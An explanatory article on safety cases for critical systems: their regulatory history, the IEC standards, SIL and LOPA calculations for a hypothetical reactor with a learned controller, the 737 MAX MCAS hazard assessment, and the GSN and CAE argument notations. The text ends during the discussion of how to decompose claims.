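# Safety cases for critical systems: how they justify automated control, and where they are weak

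## What a safety case is and why industries adopted it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the safety case, and someone else, usually a regulator, reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. Much of the early use of safety cases was in Britain, for nuclear reactors, chemical works and oil platforms. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the practice has since spread to railways, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence.

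A much-quoted definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the British military standard on safety management. In Issue 6, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page reproduces, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it has to make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The closing words matter because a developer can only show that a pump or a piece of software is safe in a particular plant, doing a particular job, under particular conditions. If the owner moves it to another plant, somebody has to make the argument again.

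*Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) distinguishes between evidence, argument and the safety case report, the document submitted to the regulator, which people often loosely call the "safety case". The evidence consists of results from tests, analyses, simulations and observations of the system. The argument explains why those results, taken together, show acceptable safety. The report summarises both and refers to everything else. Kelly describes evidence without argument as "unexplained". Kelly also quotes a definition from JSP 430, another Ministry of Defence publication, in which a safety case is a "structured set of safety documentation". A company could arguably meet that definition with a collection of test reports and audit certificates, without anyone having written down why they mean that the ship is safe.

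### A reactor with a learned controller

A hypothetical chemical plant has a reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. Cooling water carries the heat away, and a temperature controller adjusts its flow. If the reaction makes heat faster than the water removes it, the contents get hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces even more heat. The pressure rises and can eventually burst the vessel. As further defences, a separate automatic shutdown stops the feed when the temperature passes a limit, and a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

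The plant's operator now wants to replace the conventional controller, whose rules engineers wrote by hand, with a learned controller. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated experience, and this one stays fixed once in service. An adaptive controller would keep changing its behaviour while it ran the plant, which would make its safety harder to argue. The shutdown and the relief valve stay as they are.

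A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an overheating reactor. Harm can include damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people, as it does in the railway definition from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical technology (IEC, 2025). Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety function is an action, such as stopping the reactor's feed, that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard threatens. A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act, such as the temperature crossing its limit.

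In a presentation on its general safety standard, IEC (2022) explains that hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do and risk assessment determines how well it must do it. The new controller can therefore change how reliable the shutdown needs to be, even if the shutdown itself stays the same. If the learned controller lets the temperature wander more often than the old one did, the shutdown will be needed more often, and its current reliability may no longer be enough.

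Equipment fails in two ways. Random hardware failures happen when parts deteriorate, as when a valve sticks because its stem has corroded or a sensor gives out with age. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures from experience with similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, if the training data for the learned controller contained no example of a partly blocked cooling line, the controller may respond badly to every partly blocked line it meets, and a second copy fitted as a backup would respond just as badly.

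IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010), the general standard for safety-related control and protection systems, acknowledges in its introduction that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. It instead allows a team to claim that a safety function has reached its numerical target if the team has met all the requirements of the standard. The requirements draw on practical experience in industry, but the rule is still a convention, and following it does not measure how likely systematic failures are. Safety claims for learned controllers depend heavily on this rule because the parameters of a trained network do not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic except those of the underlying hardware.

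### From rules to demonstrations

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. This history, which Cullen (1996) recounts in the lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation*, is a good example of prescriptive regulation. An accident exposes a danger, legislators write a rule against it, and an owner who follows the rule has done what the law requires.

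Prescriptive rules work well where the danger is familiar and the technology changes slowly, but less well where only the designers understand the plant well. Kelly points out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, that the reasons behind prescriptive requirements tend to get lost, and that it is hard to judge whether evidence is complete when it is scattered across many documents.

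Hawkins traces the safety case to a few disasters, starting with the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The link between that fire and a legal duty is loose, but *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the nuclear safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965.

Chemical plants followed after the 1974 accident at Flixborough. A badly designed modification to the plant failed and released several tonnes of hot, pressurised cyclohexane, which exploded and killed many people. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote that the explosion profoundly influenced the British approach to major hazards onshore. Risktec also cites the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, and credits the European and British legislation that followed the two accidents with extending the safety case to major hazard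 sites generally. Flixborough is also a worrying precedent for the reactor example, because the accident began with a change to a working plant.

The turning point for the offshore industry was the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was for regulations requiring the operator to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation. By February 1992 the government was consulting on Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. The industries that adopted safety cases already paid attention to safety and had standards, but in Kelly's view they lacked a systematic examination of safety and a way of communicating it to a regulator. Under the newer, goal-based approach, the regulator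 sets an objective, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, and the operator has to demonstrate that the installation meets it.

The United States kept a largely prescriptive approach offshore. Paterson, in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, describes how the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 led to calls for something closer to the British regime. Two decades earlier, Barrell had remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government review their controls. Regulators adopted safety cases because they had lost confidence in their earlier approach, which is a reasonable motive for change but weak evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

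### What the IEC standards require

The law requires the operator to demonstrate safety. Engineers can use IEC 61508 for the technical work behind that demonstration. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems from concept to decommissioning, and one of its main purposes is to provide a basis for standards in particular industries. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants, so it applies to the reactor. For railways, IEC 62278 covers the overall process, IEC 62279 covers software and IEC 62425 covers electronic signalling systems. IEC 61513 covers instrumentation and control in nuclear power plants.

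Secondary sources disagree on whether IEC 61508 itself requires a safety case. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) wrote in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* that the standard contains an equivalent requirement, called "functional safety assessment". (Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly.) Clause 8 of Part 1 does require an assessment by that name, and the December 1997 draft (IEC, 1997) sets out the procedure. One or more competent people, with access to everybody involved and to all relevant information and equipment, examine the work in every phase and judge how far it has met the standard. They must carry out an assessment before the hazards are present. At the end they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

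The draft also has long lists of example project documents, which include an assessment plan and report, specifications, test reports and logs, but not a safety case. Clause 8 still covers functional safety assessment in the 2010 edition.

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, which is not quite equivalent to a safety case. The assessment is a verdict by people who are not responsible for the system, rather than an argument by those who are. A good assessor can reach a sound verdict from a well-organised set of documents without writing down the argument that connects them to the verdict, in which case nobody else can check it.

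The reactor team could therefore satisfy the functional safety standard without writing the argument out. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, IEC 61511 requires at least an assessment before start-up. In Britain, the regulator requires part of the argument in writing. HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing the safety reports of major hazard sites requires each report to show a direct link between each safety instrumented system, such as the automatic shutdown, and the hazard it guards against.

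The railway standards refer to the safety case by name. In the first edition of IEC 62425, it was clause 5.1, under the conditions for safety acceptance and approval (IEC, 2007). The second edition moved it to a clause of its own, clause 7 (IEC, 2025). IEC made a bigger change in IEC 62278-1:2025, which has a new clause 8 on the purpose and content of a safety case. Because IEC 62278 covers trains and fixed installations as well as signalling, the safety case is now part of the general railway process. A signalling project that complies with the three railway standards needs no further check against IEC 61508.

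### The parts of a railway safety case

IEC 62425:2025 is based on the European standard EN 50129:2018, which divides the safety case into six parts. Railway News' *Europe's EN 50129* summarises their contents.

| Part | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| 1. System definition | An account of what the system is, what it does and where it ends |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence that the project ran under a suitable quality management system |
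| 3. Safety management report | Evidence that the team correctly carried out the activities in its safety plan |
| 4. Technical safety report | Hazard analyses, failure analyses, test reports and calculations which show that the design meets its safety targets |
| 5. Related safety cases | References to the safety cases of existing or bought-in components |
| 6. Conclusion | A statement that the system is adequately safe, subject to any conditions on its use |

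Only the technical safety report deals mainly with how the equipment behaves. The quality and safety management reports deal with how people went about the work. They are needed because of systematic failures. If nobody can put a rate on design mistakes, the developer has to argue partly from the care taken to avoid and find them.

*Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, which the Irish rail regulator (CRR) publishes and works from, shows the detail expected. The safety case must define its subject precisely enough to identify the type, version and position on the network. The quality section covers topics from supplier monitoring to welder certification. In the safety section, the applicant must explain how the project looked for hazards, and the checklist covers structured lists, published accident reports and workshops in which experts try to imagine what could go wrong. If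 a section does not apply, the applicant keeps the heading and explains why. Where the safety case refers back to the project's safety plan, it must cite what the project has achieved, not what it intends to do.

Part 5 exists because few systems are entirely new. A manufacturer can write a generic safety case for a product and reuse it, and one country's authority can accept another's approval of it. Under the Irish rules, however, only a safety case for the specific application can support a decision to put a system into service. IEC 61508 has a related arrangement for components. The 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that any element for which a maker claims compliance needs a safety manual with all the information an engineer requires to build it into a larger system. The supplier of the learned controller could likewise prepare generic evidence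 about its product, but somebody would still have to argue that the controller is safe on this reactor.

### Who writes, assesses and accepts a safety case

The people responsible for a system write its safety case. Offshore, this is the operator of the installation. On an Irish railway project, it is the applicant, who normally works within the safety management system of the company that will run the trains or the track. In the reactor example, the controller's developer would supply much of the evidence, but the operator would have to be accountable for the plant's safety case because it is responsible for the local feed, maintenance and staff.

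Someone who did not do the work then has to judge it. Under the CRR, applicants should arrange an expert review of the safety case for completeness and plausibility, and submit the review with the case. IEC 61508 calls for a more independent assessor, with the degree of independence depending on what is at stake. In the 1997 draft, an independent person is enough for the lowest grade of safety function, while the strictest grade requires an independent organisation. For the grades in between, complexity, new technology and a lack of experience with similar designs are all reasons for more independence. A team that relied on a learned controller for safety would probably meet all three conditions.

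The regulator usually makes the final decision. IEC 62278-1 distinguishes acceptance, which is agreement that a system suits its purpose, from approval, which is permission to market or use it for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Neither that standard nor IEC 62425 defines an approval process, so the safety authorities have to define their own. The CRR treats the safety case as one element in forming its opinion. Bishop and Bloomfield describe conditional acceptance, in which some assumptions are plausible but unverified when the system goes live, and the operator has to monitor them in service.

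Safety cases can be expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software for the computer-based protection system at Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, probably more than developing it, and that the delay to start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. They advised building the safety case alongside the design, since developers who add it afterwards often find the necessary evidence slow and costly to produce. Intertek (2026), a certification company with an interest in early engagement, gives much the same advice about functional safety assessments.

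## Stating the claim and setting the safety target

Every safety case has a top claim, the statement that the rest of the document supports. "The new controller is safe" is a poor top claim because no test result could count against it. The reactor's operator needs a claim that an assessor could show to be false, such as this one:

> While this version of the learned controller runs this reactor on its usual product, with the shutdown and relief valve in service and the feed and cooling water within the listed limits, the frequency of a runaway is no more than 5 in a million per year, and no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable.

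A runaway here means an overheating that gets past every defence and bursts the vessel.

"This version" has to cover the software, the trained parameters, the computer and the sensors. Two networks with identical code can behave differently if they were trained differently, so a product name and release number do not identify a learned controller. If the supplier retrains the controller, it becomes a different system, and the operator has to argue the claim again.

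The claim also has to specify what the controller will be used for. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process-plant standard IEC 61511, requires the hazard assessment to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and process upsets as well as normal operation. An operator who prefers to keep the old controller for start-up can do so, but then has to include that limit in the claim and make sure staff observe it.

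The listed limits define the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the operator claims the system is safe. For a conventional controller, a range for each variable is often enough. A learned controller can also fail on a combination of conditions, such as warm cooling water and an unusually concentrated feed, if its training included each one but never both at once. The limits should also refer to quantities the plant's instruments can measure. Deposits inside the cooling jacket make a reactor harder to cool, but ordinary instruments can't measure their thickness, so a limit on deposits would need an indirect check.

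Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, work through this step for a hypothetical metro with a new automatic train control system. They define the system's boundary and environment before the hazard analysis begins, including fallen leaves on the track and trains that lack the new equipment. They also state their assumption that the flood risk is negligible, so that someone who knows the local river can object if it is wrong.

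Nobody can check a runaway frequency of 5 in a million per year by watching the reactor, because the average wait for one runaway would be 200,000 years. People can only test the claim through its parts: how often the controller loses control of the temperature, how often the shutdown fails to act, and how often the relief valve sticks.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The reactor's claim combines a fixed numerical limit with a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Another common rule is that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

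A fixed limit is the easiest to check, but people often apply it to the wrong quantity. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, describes how this happens in chemical plants. HSE's published criteria treat a worker's yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Both figures cover everything at work that could kill that person, but companies often use the one-in-a-million figure as the limit for a single event, such as one vessel bursting. To convert between the two kinds of limit, a company has to know how many such hazards the site has and how much time the most exposed worker spends near them. Beedle typically sees single-event targets of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, so the reactor's 5 in a million is towards the strict end.

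British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since the 1949 judgment in Edwards v National Coal Board, this has meant that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator who has met a numerical limit may therefore still have to reduce risk further. Beedle calculates that if an accident that would kill one worker has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the operator can still justify spending about £80,000 on reducing it. At 1 in 100,000 the figure is about £4,000, which pays for very little engineering. ALARP is weak because the calculation needs a monetary value for a life and nobody has settled how large a disproportion counts as gross, so an operator who wants to stop spending has some room to choose assumptions that justify doing so.

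Comparing the new system with the existing one avoids both problems, because people already tolerate the old risk. Fowler and Graebner's metro, for example, has to run trains closer together without any loss of safety. For the reactor, the old system's failure rate is hard to establish. If the old controller failed dangerously about once in ten years, a decade of plant records might contain two failures or none, and either would give a poor estimate of the true rate. Requiring only that the new system be no less safe also lets a badly protected plant stay that way. Where the old system is a person, Fowler and Graebner warn that it would be naive to expect fewer accidents from a computer before checking that it can match the person's skill and experience. The same problem arises with driverless cars.

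For the reactor, the most sensible approach is to treat the fixed limit as a ceiling and reduce risk below it as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). The old controller's record is still useful, because a new controller that visibly does worse needs an explanation, whatever its calculated risk.

### Finding the hazards

A target applies to a particular hazard, so the team has to find the hazards first. Chemical plants commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). People who know the plant divide it into sections and, for each section, apply guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse" to properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. For "less" cooling flow, the team asks what could reduce the flow, what would happen as a result and what protection the plant has. The causes might include a blocked line, a worn pump or a controller that sets the flow too low. An engineer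 could read the old controller's rules to see when it would do that, but with a learned controller, the team may only be able to record that it might.

To build a fault tree, an analyst puts one bad event at the top and works backwards to find the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several failures all have to happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

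A fault tree's value depends on the choice of the event at the top. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX's stabilizer trim system, which the FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, has released in redacted form, took its top events from an earlier hazard assessment. If that assessment misses a hazard, no fault tree will cover it, and if it underrates one, the safety target for the fault tree will be too lenient.

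Fault trees deal mainly with component failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They diagram who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe, and then why a controller might give it anyway. STPA sorts unsafe control actions into four types.

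| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The temperature rises and the controller does not ask for more cooling water |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The controller cools the reactor so hard that the reaction stalls and unreacted feed builds up |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller asks for more water after the reaction has begun to outrun the cooling |
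| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The controller cuts the water back before the excess heat has gone |

Overcooling a reactor is dangerous because it leaves unreacted feed in the vessel, and a large amount of it can react at once if the vessel warms up again. This hazard is easy to overlook because a cold reactor seems safe. A learned controller penalized only for high temperatures could drift into overcooling without any component failing. STPA suits learned controllers fairly well because analysts can list the unsafe commands without knowing how the network works. To explain why the network would give an unsafe command, they have to examine its training, which is harder than reading a rule.

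People can also cause hazards on purpose. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1, requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. In the reactor, that would include somebody feeding the controller false temperature readings.

None of these methods can show that the list of hazards is complete. A HAZOP team can show that it applied every guide word to every section of the drawing, and an STPA team can show that it considered every command in the diagram, but neither can show that the drawing or diagram includes everything that matters. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of an international panel of aviation authorities, attributes accidents partly to limits on people's ability to imagine and foresee possible situations. A second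 team using a different method provides some reassurance if it finds nothing new, though two teams from the same industry may well miss the same hazards. The top claim therefore always rests on an unproved assumption that the team has found the hazards that matter, and the safety case should state this assumption.

### Safety integrity levels

Once the team has a hazard and a tolerable frequency, it can work out how reliable the safety function has to be. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade this required reliability by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The measure depends on how often the function has to act, and HSE's *Control systems* sets the threshold at once a year. A function that has to act once a year or less works in low-demand mode, and its measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it fails to act when called on. For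 a function that has to act more often or works all the time, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
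| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.1 that has to act once a year will fail about 0.1 times a year, which is close to 10⁻⁵ per hour. At higher demand rates, the PFD is no longer useful, because a demand is likely to arrive after the function breaks but before its next test.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve that closes. Suppliers quote SILs for individual parts, but HSE notes that a plant still has to confirm the level for the complete function. IEC discourages relying on a single SIL 4 function in process plants, because that level of reliability is hard to achieve and harder to maintain. If the analysis shows that one is needed, the team should consider changing the process or adding another layer of protection, according to the standard.

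### The target for the reactor's shutdown

The tolerable frequency of a runaway is 5 in a million per year. Controller failures cause 0.1 demands per year, or one every ten years on average. The relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without the automatic shutdown, the frequency of a runaway would therefore be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, which is 200 times the tolerable frequency. The shutdown's PFD must therefore be at most 1/200, or 0.005. That falls between 0.001 and 0.01, the range for SIL 2, so the shutdown is a SIL 2 function.

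Engineers call this calculation layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Beedle works through a similar example in which a buffer vessel can overfill and burst. A target of 1 in a million per year gives a PFD of 0.0083, which requires SIL 2. With a target of 1 in 100,000, SIL 1 would be enough. The choice of target can therefore matter more than any refinement in the failure data. Beedle also lowers the estimated risk because no operator is near the vessel 90% of the time. The reactor calculation makes no such adjustment, because its target limits runaways rather than the deaths that might follow.

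Suppose that the shutdown has one channel, made up of one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, and that the channel has 1 undetected dangerous failure per million hours, meaning one that nobody notices until the next test or the next demand. The plant tests the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The PFD is therefore about one in a million per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2, or 0.0044. With this shutdown, the frequency of a runaway is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0044, or 4.4 in a million per year, just within the limit of 5 in a million per year.

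The margin is thin, because the PFD would rise above 0.005 if the plant routinely carried out the yearly test more than about seven weeks late. The PFD is also an average over the year. The chance that the channel has failed rises from close to zero straight after a test to nearly 0.009 just before the next one.

The 0.0044 covers only random hardware failures. To claim SIL 2, the team must also follow the standard's methods for avoiding systematic failures and, as HSE explains, meet minimum requirements for fault tolerance and automatic fault detection. A single channel can have a low enough PFD and still not meet these requirements. The multiplication is valid only if the controller, the shutdown and the relief valve fail independently. IEC warns that they may not if the control and protection systems use similar equipment.

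A safety function must be capable of removing enough risk when everything works, and how often it fails matters only if it can do so. Fowler and Graebner think that safety assessments have often neglected this more basic condition by concentrating on reliability. If the reaction goes on heating the vessel for some time after the feed stops, a shutdown that trips too late will not prevent the runaway, however reliably it trips. The relief valve likewise has to be large enough for the gas and liquid that a runaway would produce. The PFD does not account for a late trip point or an undersized valve.

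### How much credit an ordinary controller can get

The figure of 0.1 demands per year comes from a limit in IEC 61511. Under clause 8.2.2, a team may not assume that a control system that does not conform to the standard has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 0.088 dangerous failures per year, which engineers round up to 0.1.

The limit is where SIL 1 begins on the scale for continuous operation. A team that claims a lower failure rate is in effect relying on the controller as a safety function, so HSE treats that controller as safety-related. The operator would then have to develop, test and maintain it to the standard. This would be a heavy burden for a learned controller, so most operators would probably accept the 0.1 and rely on the shutdown.

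The consultancy Kenexis calls the clause probably the most argued-over sentence in IEC 61511. Beedle gives a good reason to object to it. On a site with 200 control loops, 0.1 dangerous failures per loop per year would mean one every two or three weeks, which seems too many. From informal questioning of LOPA teams and a look at how often safety functions had to act, Beedle infers that 0.1 is near the high end of real rates. Many of the failures are also slow drifts that operators catch in time. Beedle still advises against assuming 0.01, because the controller would then have to meet the standard.

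This evidence comes from conventional control loops, which fail mostly because of faults in sensors, valves and electronics. The learned controller depends on the same sensors and valves and adds a new source of error. The clause limits how optimistic a team's estimate may be, but it does not establish how well a particular controller performs. If this controller causes more than 0.1 demands per year, the team has to use the higher figure. The team needs testing and operating experience to show that the rate does not exceed 0.1.

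### How a wrong assumption spoiled the target for MCAS

IEC requires the hazard assessment to record the team's assumed demand rates and failure rates, and any risk reduction it credited to people stepping in. In process plants, HSE typically allows a 1 in 10 chance, or 1 in 100 at best, that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. Boeing's assessment of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX relied more heavily on pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed.

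The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It activated when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A high reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough.

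NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigators, shows that Boeing identified the hazard that MCAS might act when it should not. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning it could reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. The two more serious grades were "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The hazard's classification determined its safety target. Under the European rule reproduced in the analysis that the FAA released, a major failure condition has to be "remote", which European guidance puts at no more than about 1 in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one has to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance puts at no more than about 1 in a billion flight hours, and must not result from a single failure. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS act on one sensor.

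Boeing chose "major" because it assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and immediately correct it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds. Boeing also tested the hazard on pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that it simulated the stabilizer's movement without the fault that would cause it. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A crew with a real sensor fault would therefore have to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single clear one the pilots faced in the simulator.

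Meanwhile, Boeing made MCAS more powerful by extending it to lower speeds and increasing its maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted by AirInsight. The NTSB says that after a revision in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator and kept the classification. The JATR panel, however, found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed or validated its design assumptions.

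Official accounts differ on how much movement Boeing considered. Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator assessments had included movement to MCAS's full authority. The Indonesian report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, about a third of the maximum. It also found that Boeing had not considered repeated activations. These mattered because if the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

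On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. In one six-minute period, an automated system called MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each command, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

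On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, then switched it off again when the problem returned, and landed safely. A crew could therefore save the aircraft, but according to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had in effect relied on a response that pilots might not manage, so the rest of its analysis could have been free of arithmetical errors and still have used the wrong safety target.

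The JATR panel also noted that the angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous generation of 737. Certification covered the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were in neither group, although MCAS now depended on them. The panel recommended that regulators also examine unchanged parts that affect the changed ones. On the reactor, that would include the old temperature sensor, which the operator has no plans to replace. The learned controller may react to a faulty reading from it in a way the old controller never did.

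## Building the argument from claims to evidence

The reactor's operator now has a top claim and a calculation that puts runaways at 4.4 in a million per year. To object to a particular step, an assessor also needs to see how the claim depends on specific test reports, drawings and maintenance records. When engineers write this argument in ordinary prose, it is often hard to follow. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) reprints a passage from a real industrial safety case that cites two other documents, refers to "hazard 17" and mentions operating limits that somebody still has to introduce. The passage never makes clear what the reader should conclude.

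### Toulmin's model and the two notations

The usual ways of diagramming a safety argument go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into claims, grounds, warrants and backing. Suppose an engineer claims that a reactor's relief valve will open at its set pressure. The grounds are the facts offered in support, such as a successful bench test last March. The warrant is the general rule that leads from those facts to the claim, here that a valve which opens on the bench will also open in the plant. The backing is the reason to trust the rule, perhaps long experience with valves of this type. Someone who objects that the reactor's product clogs valves in service accepts the grounds but disputes the warrant.

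Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard, closely follows Toulmin's model. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that a CAE claim is the same as Toulmin's, evidence corresponds to the grounds, and the argument combines the warrant and the backing. The University of York developed the other main notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, defines six core elements.

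| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest equivalent in CAE | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a statement that is true or false | Claim | The relief valve opens at its set pressure |
| Strategy | A description of how the sub-goals support the goal | Argument | Argue over each way the valve could fail |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence | Bench test report |
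| Context | Information that defines or limits a goal or strategy | Part of the claim or its supporting text | The list of limits on feed and cooling water |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | A claim marked as an assumption | The plant tests the shutdown on time |
| Justification | A reason for wording a goal or choosing a strategy in a certain way | Part of the argument | IEC 61511 permits this method of calculation |

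Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in context of". The arrows must not form a loop, since a goal would then help to support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal shows that the author has not yet developed the argument for it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to, but assumptions and context also apply to everything beneath that element, so an assumption near the top, such as "all credible hazards have been identified", can affect hundreds of elements below it.

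A GSN author can connect a goal directly to its sub-goals and leave out the strategy. CAE normally puts an argument node between a claim and its support, where the author can explain the step. The other differences between the two notations are mostly a matter of taste. Kelly reports that companies which adopted GSN, for projects such as the Eurofighter's avionics and London's Jubilee Line extension, found their arguments easier to understand and agreed on them sooner. This is fairly weak evidence, because it is testimony from adopters relayed by one of GSN's main promoters. The GSN standard warns that drawing an argument does not establish that it is true.

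### Splitting a claim into smaller ones

Adelard's engineers studied real safety cases and grouped the steps in them into five kinds, which they call blocks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the blocks in a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when the operator replaced "the controller is safe" with a limit on the frequency of runaways. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as a real reactor, with a claim about something equivalent, such as a simulated one. Calculation derives one value from others, and evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a record. Decomposition divides a claim into parts.

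Decomposition usually needs a side claim that the step is legitimate. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for evidence that the list of parts is complete and that the claim "distributes" over them, meaning that it is true of the whole if it is true of every part. Many claims don't distribute. For example, a reactor can weigh more than a tonne even if each of its parts weighs less. Similarly, it can be unsafe even if every part works correctly.

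| Split by | Sub-claims for the reactor | Side claim that the parts cover the whole | Side claim that the parts do not interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The plant prevents overheating; the plant prevents overcooling | The team has found every hazard that matters | Protection against one hazard does not make another worse |
| Component | The controller, sensors, shutdown and relief valve each meet their specifications | The list includes shared items such as power supplies | No component disturbs another |
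| Life-cycle stage | The specification is right; the plant matches it; maintenance keeps it that way | The stages include later modifications | Work at one stage does not undo an earlier result |
| Operating mode | The reactor is safe during start-up, normal running and shutdown | Every state of the plant belongs to one of the modes | Changing from one mode to another is safe |

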